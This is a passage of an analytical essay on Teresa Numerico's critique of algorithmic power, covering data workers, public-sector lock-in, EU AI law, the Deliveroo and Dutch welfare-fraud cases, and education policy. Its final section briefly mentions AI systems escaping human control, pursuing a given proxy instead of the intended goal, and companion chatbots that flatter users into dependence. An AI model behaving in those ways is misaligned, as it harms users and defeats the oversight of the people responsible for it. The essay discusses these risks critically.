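Numerico keeps at least part of this distinction. Besides the users whose activity leaves data behind, she describes people paid to label pictures, remove violent material or rate a chatbot's answers. She writes that they are decisive for the results but often hidden. Sartori thinks Numerico only touches on the global side of this work, and mentions the Kenyan firm that labelled text for OpenAI. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that the firm's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Tiziano Bonini of the University of Siena, the remaining participant, adds that the industry draws on people whom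 wars and climate disasters have left with few other ways to earn money. These workers have a clearer grievance than most users because they have an employer and a wage to dispute.

### Public contracts

Governments can also become dependent on a platform. Numerico argues in the tycoons essay that technology companies want the state as a large customer and encourage the belief that public offices need to automate their decisions. A contract brings the company public money and access to citizens' data. It can also produce lock-in, making it too expensive or difficult for the government to switch suppliers.

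A welfare office might buy a system to assess claims. After a few years, its records are in the supplier's format, its staff know how to use only the supplier's software, and some of its rules are implemented only in the supplier's code. A rival's offer now has to be low enough to offset the cost of moving all this while benefit payments continue. The office still has the right to cancel the contract, but the supplier can raise the price a lot before cancelling makes sense.

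She thinks the dependence is mutual, because many of the companies need public contracts to survive, above all in defence and space. She hopes that officials who understand the danger will demand more control. Her argument about lock-in applies even to software that works well, which may be the software an office depends on most.

### Bonini on capitalism and resistance

Numerico describes Bonini as the most critical of the three respondents. He agrees with her that prediction is not neutral, but says this has long been familiar in the social study of technology. He thinks she alludes to the making of value from data without analysing how companies accumulate wealth and exploit people. Rudan makes a similar complaint about *Big data e algoritmi*. She reads the book as saying little more than that data acquire value inside a database, where they can be related to one another.

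Bonini also doubts that platform capitalism is very new. He cites the geographers Jamie Peck and Rachel Phillips, who argue that the drive towards monopoly recurs throughout capitalism's history.

In her reply, Numerico accepts most of this, including the continuity with industrial capitalism. She answers with the account of rent and risk, and with the claim that digital records let companies profit from informal work, unpaid care and everyday social life, sometimes without the people involved realising it. She also listed an article on the subject, "Capitalismo delle piattaforme", as forthcoming in the *Rivista Italiana di Filosofia Politica*. The reply improves substantially on her opening article, but she gives no figures for how much platforms earn from commissions, advertising or public contracts, so she cannot show which source of power matters most. Railways and telephone companies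 also charged for a connection they controlled, which supports Bonini on the question of novelty.

Bonini's other objection concerns resistance. Numerico had called for education in critical thinking, but Bonini replies that it cannot be handed down by social scientists to everyone else. In *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024), he and Emiliano Treré found that many gig workers could not define an algorithm but had learned to get around its effects. In 2019, for example, American reporters found Uber and Lyft drivers at an airport near Washington switching off their apps together, so that the system registered a shortage and raised fares. Bonini warns against assuming that algorithmic subjectivation always succeeds. Foucault similarly held that there is no power without resistance.

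Cuppini, Frapporti and colleagues (2022) made a related point before the round table. In *Capitalism in the Age of Platforms*, they argue that an effective critique should start from the movements and struggles of the people platforms depend on.

In her reply, Numerico says that action can be effective without theory, but that criticism can strengthen people already in an unequal fight. She thinks digital power is harder to resist than a factory owner's because the machines may be thousands of kilometres away and outsiders cannot see how they interpret data. Both she and Bonini have a point. The drivers did not need philosophy of science to raise their fares, but the company could change its pricing formula the next day. A courier refused by a bank is in an even weaker position, because she acts alone and may not know which entry in her file counted against her.

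### Is the industry as weak as she says?

Numerico finds hope in the limits of the technology. Antonelli notes that *Big data e algoritmi* already described the imperfections and contradictions that held back the vision of total control. Numerico went further in the tycoons essay of January 2025, where she described an industry in crisis. She argued that AI companies lacked a business model that could justify their investments, that driverless cars could not get past testing, and that training data would soon become scarce.

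Her claim about cars was out of date when she made it. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By late 2024 it was selling more than 150,000 rides a week in several American cities.

The claim about money was better supported, since OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. Numerico asked who would pay for systems that regularly make things up, and a great many people did. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at over $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion the year before. The company was still spending more than it earned, so the investment had not yet paid for itself, but it had many customers besides the state.

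On data, she relied partly on Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. She also argued that machine-written text could not replace it, because Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had shown that models trained repeatedly on other models' output get worse. But in the same essay she thought it more than probable that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its model, which rivalled ChatGPT, on ChatGPT's answers. A shortage may still come, since the estimated period runs to 2032, but if she was right about DeepSeek, machine-written text can make up for some of it.

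Most of Numerico's account of power does not depend on these claims. A bank can harm the courier with an accurate score, and a booking site can charge rent while its owner prospers. If AI companies are richer and their products more useful than she expected, a welfare office will find it harder to do without them. Their success would weaken her explanation that they court the state because they lack other customers, and her confidence that their supposed crisis would make it easier for governments to refuse them.

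## How does she think AI should be governed?

Numerico's answer has grown more specific. In 2019 she asked who governs AI systems and for what purpose, and she wanted societies to choose democratically among the available technical methods. In July 2026 she told an Italian parliamentary committee what kind of agency should supervise AI, who should take part in trials of new systems, and at what age school pupils should specialise.

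### From transparency to limits

In *La discriminazione inevitabile di un sistema ristretto di potere* (spring 2021), Numerico reviewed a book by Aurélie Jean, a French scientist who builds algorithmic models and holds programmers responsible for the prejudices in their code. Numerico agreed but thought Jean had not gone far enough. She argued that political and social problems have no optimal solution when many opposed interests are at stake, so delegating the decision to an algorithm is a bad strategy even if its programmers are conscientious.

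In her critique of algorithmic reason, from the same year, Numerico is more accommodating. She lists what people would have to settle before accepting algorithms as useful for decisions under uncertainty. She wants transparency about how the system decides, what it is for, what data it was trained on and how those data were collected. She also wants accountability and auditing of the results, and explainable machine learning techniques. In the hiring system, transparency would let an applicant know that the company trained the program on its managers' ratings, an audit would check whom it turned away, and an explanation would show her which entries lowered her score. Numerico doesn't say who should carry out the audit, or what should happen to a system that fails it.

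Soon after the European Commission proposed its AI Act, Numerico (2021) noted in *Intelligenza Artificiale, potenzialità e limiti del regolamento Ue* that it was the first general legal framework for AI and that it sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. By January 2025 the Act was law, and she was more critical of it. In her essay on the tycoons, she called the new rules a "small, timid form of regulation" and demanded that democracies go further and limit "the brute force of extracting statistical hypotheses from personal data".

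Under a transparency rule, a bank could score the courier as long as she could find out how it did so. A limit on hypotheses would forbid some scores even if they were accurate and the bank fully explained them. Numerico does not say which hypotheses she would forbid, so it is hard to tell how much scoring she wants to rule out.

### What European law already does

The EU's AI Act forbids some inferences. Its first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, two days after her essay appeared. They prohibit using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, or to deduce political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. She asked for limits of this kind, though the word "solely" leaves room for tools that combine a profile with other evidence.

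The Act treats most of the systems she writes about as high-risk and permits them under conditions. Companies that sell software for hiring, credit scoring or welfare claims have to examine their data for bias, keep records, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. People harmed by a decision can ask what part the system played in it. These rules cover much of her 2021 list. The companies must also document for the authorities what the system optimises, but nobody has to ask the public whether it is the right thing to optimise.

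These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Numerico's evidence to parliament, dated 21 July, does not mention the amendment, although it postpones the protection she was discussing by sixteen months.

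In the meantime, the courier has some protection under the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by machine. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The regulation still applies if a bank clerk merely passes on the refusal.

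Other laws deal with platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and to assess the risks their recommendations pose to minors and public debate. The Digital Markets Act restricts what a few dominant firms may do to the businesses that depend on them. The European Commission added Booking.com to these firms in May 2024, so the site can no longer stop hotels from charging less elsewhere. Hotels can now use lower prices to attract direct bookings, but the Act does not cap the commission Booking.com charges them.

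The rules on platform work, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026, come closest to her demand. They forbid a delivery company to use riders' data to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union, however accurate the prediction. They also require a human to make any decision to suspend or close a rider's account. "Timid" therefore fairly describes the rules on credit and hiring, which regulate scores without addressing whether they should exist, but it understates how far the bans go.

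### The Deliveroo ruling

Numerico's example of the law at work is "Frank", the algorithm that Deliveroo used in Italy to decide which riders could book shifts first. Riders with the best statistics could book shifts from 11 o'clock on Monday, and the others had to wait until three or five in the afternoon. The statistics recorded how reliably riders turned up for booked shifts and how often they worked at the busiest times. A rider who went on strike without cancelling a day ahead lost points and then had to choose from the remaining shifts.

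Three unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna found that the system discriminated against riders who took part in strikes. It awarded the unions €50,000. Numerico describes the ruling as a condemnation for breaching the workers' statute, Italy's 1970 law on employees' rights. The court relied instead on a 2003 decree against discrimination at work. The decree protects personal beliefs, and the judge read it as covering union activity. This matters because the decree protected the riders whether or not they were employees, and platforms in many countries dispute that riders are employees.

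Deliveroo never showed the court exactly how it calculated the rankings. The unions had produced enough evidence of a disadvantage that the company had to justify it, which it could not do. Deliveroo made exceptions for riders who had had an accident or whose app had failed, so the judge treated its disregard of other reasons for absence as a choice.

This is good evidence for Numerico's later point that objective functions need as much scrutiny as training data. The ranking rewarded attendance, which punished strikers without anybody entering union membership into a database. But the case also suggests that she sometimes puts too much weight on explaining how systems work, because the unions won by showing what this one did to people. However, the ruling came late, about two months after Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system.

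### The Dutch fraud systems

In the round table that Semi edited, Laura Sartori describes a case with much more serious consequences. She writes that the Dutch government and tax authority used an automated system from 2014 to 2021 to find fraud among families receiving benefits, and that Rotterdam used a separate one from 2017 to 2021. Sartori puts less blame on the data than on the choice of criteria and the failure to check how well the systems worked. The systems used gender, migration background and knowledge of Dutch as proxies for a person's tendency to cheat.

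Her account of the national system seems to combine at least two systems. One was SyRI, which linked government databases to pick out people for investigation. The other was the tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits, which counted not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayments, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

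Numerico does not discuss these cases, so what follows applies her argument to them. An audit would have been the easiest of her remedies to carry out. Suppose a city has 30,000 claimants, of whom 3% cheat, and its system flags 70% of the cheats and 10% of the honest claimants. It would flag 630 cheats and 2,910 honest people, so more than four in five of the people it sends to investigators would have done nothing wrong. The city would soon notice this if it counted the results of its investigations.

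Opening the objective function to debate would go further. The same records that a city searches for fraud could help it find people who have never claimed a benefit they are entitled to. The technique would hardly change, but a mistake would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an unjustified investigation. An engineer cannot settle which search a city should run first, and a council could debate that choice without knowing any machine learning.

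A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The state had refused to disclose how the model worked, and the judges held that people therefore could not check the model or defend themselves. Transparency mattered more here than in Bologna, because someone who does not know that a system has flagged her cannot show a court that it put her at a disadvantage.

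### Her evidence to parliament

In July 2026 Numerico criticized the Italian decree that would implement the AI Act. The government had divided supervision between two existing bodies, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency. She objects that neither is independent of the government, although both would have to inspect public offices. She also expects their overlapping powers to lead to lawsuits from the companies they try to fine. She would have preferred a single autonomous agency, "as the AI Act provides". The Act does require authorities to act independently, but it allows a country to have several.

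She is angrier that the decree requires ministries to do all this without new spending, which she calls a guarantee of failure, close to deliberate self-deception. She thinks the lack of funds will do particular damage to the "sandboxes", where companies try out new systems under official supervision, and warns that these may become places for firms to lobby. She wants unions, patients' groups, consumer associations and local authorities to take part, and would include small savers and people who need credit in trials of financial technology.

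The decree also gives workers a right to intelligible reasons when AI has influenced a decision about them. Numerico asks why anyone should use an opaque algorithm even to help decide on a dismissal, and why the article leaves out people who seek welfare, credit or insurance. She would bar employers from using data gathered during work to discipline a worker unless the worker explicitly consents. That exception is difficult to reconcile with her own account of power, because an employee who fears for her job can hardly refuse.

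To explain why some decisions should stay with people, she cites the economist Kenneth Arrow. In 1950 he proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one while meeting a few mild conditions, such as that no single person always gets their way. An older puzzle gives the idea. A council can spend its money on housing (H), schools (S) or clinics (C), and three equal groups of residents rank them as follows:

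H > S > C  
S > C > H  
C > H > S

Two-thirds of residents prefer housing to schools, two-thirds prefer schools to clinics, and two-thirds prefer clinics to housing. Whichever option the council picks, there is another that most residents prefer.

Arrow's theorem implies that neither an algorithm nor a vote can find the right answer to this. It supports her view that the choice is political, but it does not show that people would make it better than an algorithm would. It also has little to do with the courier's loan, since the bank is estimating a risk rather than combining people's rankings.

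Her other example, the work of the computer scientist Sanmay Das and colleagues on services for homeless people, fits better. In her summary, whoever allocates help must choose which group to favour and whether to aim for short-term or long-term benefits. Numerico says that algorithms can only make such choices explicit, and that an official should then take responsibility for them. Das is more hopeful. In the abstract of his talk at the 2026 SIpEIA conference, where Numerico also spoke, he promises to discuss where AI can help most. Making a hidden choice explicit is already a considerable help, which is hard to reconcile with her statement in the same brief that she sees no reason to give such systems even a preparatory role.

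The committees gave the decree a favourable opinion with observations on 29 July, according to *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a notice from Ance, the Italian builders' association. Ance had also given evidence, and reported that themes from its submission featured prominently in the opinion.

### Is democratic control still possible?

All these proposals rely on public institutions, and Paola Rudan doubts that those institutions can carry them out. In her contribution to the round table that Semi edited, she warns against trusting in democratic control, which she says neoliberal politics has made largely ineffective through algorithms. She thinks Numerico still imagines a citizen who reads, forms an opinion and holds power to account. In Rudan's view, platforms sort people into separate groups by sex, race and class, which makes it harder for those at the bottom to recognise a common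 interest, and states are remodelling themselves on platforms. She argues that better access to data would not solve this and that any change depends on collective action across the groups.

Numerico welcomes the argument but does not really answer it. She mostly points to the technology's weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data and its unreliable predictions, but these do not show that parliaments or regulators can control it. She adds that regulation, education and concrete action belong to "a single strategy", in which resistance from below and critical theory strengthen each other.

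The two court cases support a better reply to Rudan than the one Numerico wrote. Unions brought the case against Deliveroo, and a coalition that included the largest Dutch union federation brought the one against SyRI. Rudan is right that organised groups had to act, because a single rider or claimant would have struggled to prove anything. But these groups won by using courts and laws that democratic states had created, so those institutions were not as empty as Rudan suggests.

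Numerico also speaks of decolonising AI, which for her means taking back both the tools for connecting people and the power to interpret data about them. She wants people to assert local needs against systems that are claimed to suit everybody, without replacing those systems with another universal solution. She gives no example in her reply, but one might be CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery cooperatives whose members share software and set their own rules. Her 2026 brief moves in this direction by recommending open-source systems for purposes such as care, with unions and associations among the partners.

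### Who should teach whom?

Tiziano Bonini agrees that people need a critical spirit but finds Numerico's call for education too general, and writes that it may remain ineffective without a "theory of practice". He also finds it paternalistic, and thinks critical social science can at most educate itself. He wants researchers to work together with workers, observing how they already deal with algorithms and building theories from that. Numerico's reply in the round table was no more specific about what the education would contain.

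In the 2026 brief, Numerico wants all pupils to share the same full-time schooling until they are sixteen, with group work, tutors and less attention to marks, and to specialise only afterwards. She fears that the decree's optional AI lessons would reach only the schools that already have money and expertise. She argues that because teenagers confide in chatbots, schools must offer them something more interesting than a machine that agrees with them. She also wants training for adults, paid for with public money so that technology companies don't design it.

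The educators Numerico takes as models partly answer Bonini's complaint about paternalism. Paulo Freire, the Brazilian author of *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, attacked teaching that treats pupils as passive recipients of facts. Lorenzo Milani, an Italian priest, ran a school in which poor children wrote together about the injustice of their own education. Numerico therefore wants teachers to act as facilitators and never lecture from a position of authority. But she presents this plan as a professor addressing a parliament, and she does not say what the riders Bonini studied might teach in such a school.

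She sums up the aim as teaching people to ask questions and not to trust the answers. Taken literally, this is poor advice, because a pupil who distrusts a chatbot, a textbook and a doctor equally has no way to choose among them. Elsewhere in the brief she asks schools to teach pupils how to verify claims, which is a better goal because it can also give them reasons to trust.

### Correct knowledge without universal truth

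Her theory of democracy has the same difficulty. In her opening article in the round table that Semi edited, Numerico writes that democracy rests on "access to correct knowledge", but in the article's last sentence she says that we must give up the universality of knowledge and truth to protect a plural and negotiated social justice. Rudan seems to have missed this, since she lists the universality of knowledge among Numerico's conditions for democratic control.

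If giving up universality means that nothing is true for everyone, the two statements conflict. A mother whom the Dutch tax authority accused of fraud needs to say that the accusation is false. Saying that it is false from her point of view would not help her much, because the authority also has a point of view and has more power to act on it.

Numerico can keep both statements if she means something weaker, that no single description captures everything about a person and that every claim must stay open to challenge. The mother can then insist both that she committed no fraud and that a risk score leaves out most of what matters about her family. Numerico's later evidence fits this weaker reading. In it, she defends modern science for its shared checks and repeatable experiments, and contrasts it with a priestly authority that announces what is credible. But an experiment is worth repeating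 only if its result should hold for whoever repeats it. Numerico rejects universal truth, when her argument only requires her to reject claims that nobody can check.

### AI safety

Numerico argues against fatalism by quoting the statement that "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future." It comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review by about a hundred experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report covers general-purpose AI, including the possibility that future systems could escape human control, and the experts disagreed about how likely this is. Numerico does not discuss this and applies the quotation to automated decisions about people's rights.

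Like researchers who worry about advanced AI, she fears that a system will pursue the quantity somebody gave it instead of what that person wanted, and she cites Brian Christian's book on this subject, *The Alignment Problem*. In 2019 she had also taken from Wiener the worry that machines could shut people out of decisions because people are too slow to keep up. But she sees control mainly as a matter of which people have it, and she usually finds a company or a public office behind the machine.

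In her 2026 evidence, she asks legislators to define what people cannot or do not want to delegate to digital agents. She mostly has in mind companions that flatter their users and make them dependent, and she wants rules before the habit spreads, which did not happen with social networks. A rule about what to delegate works only if the agent follows it, and the evidence, the essay on the tycoons and the round table do not cover what to do if it doesn't.
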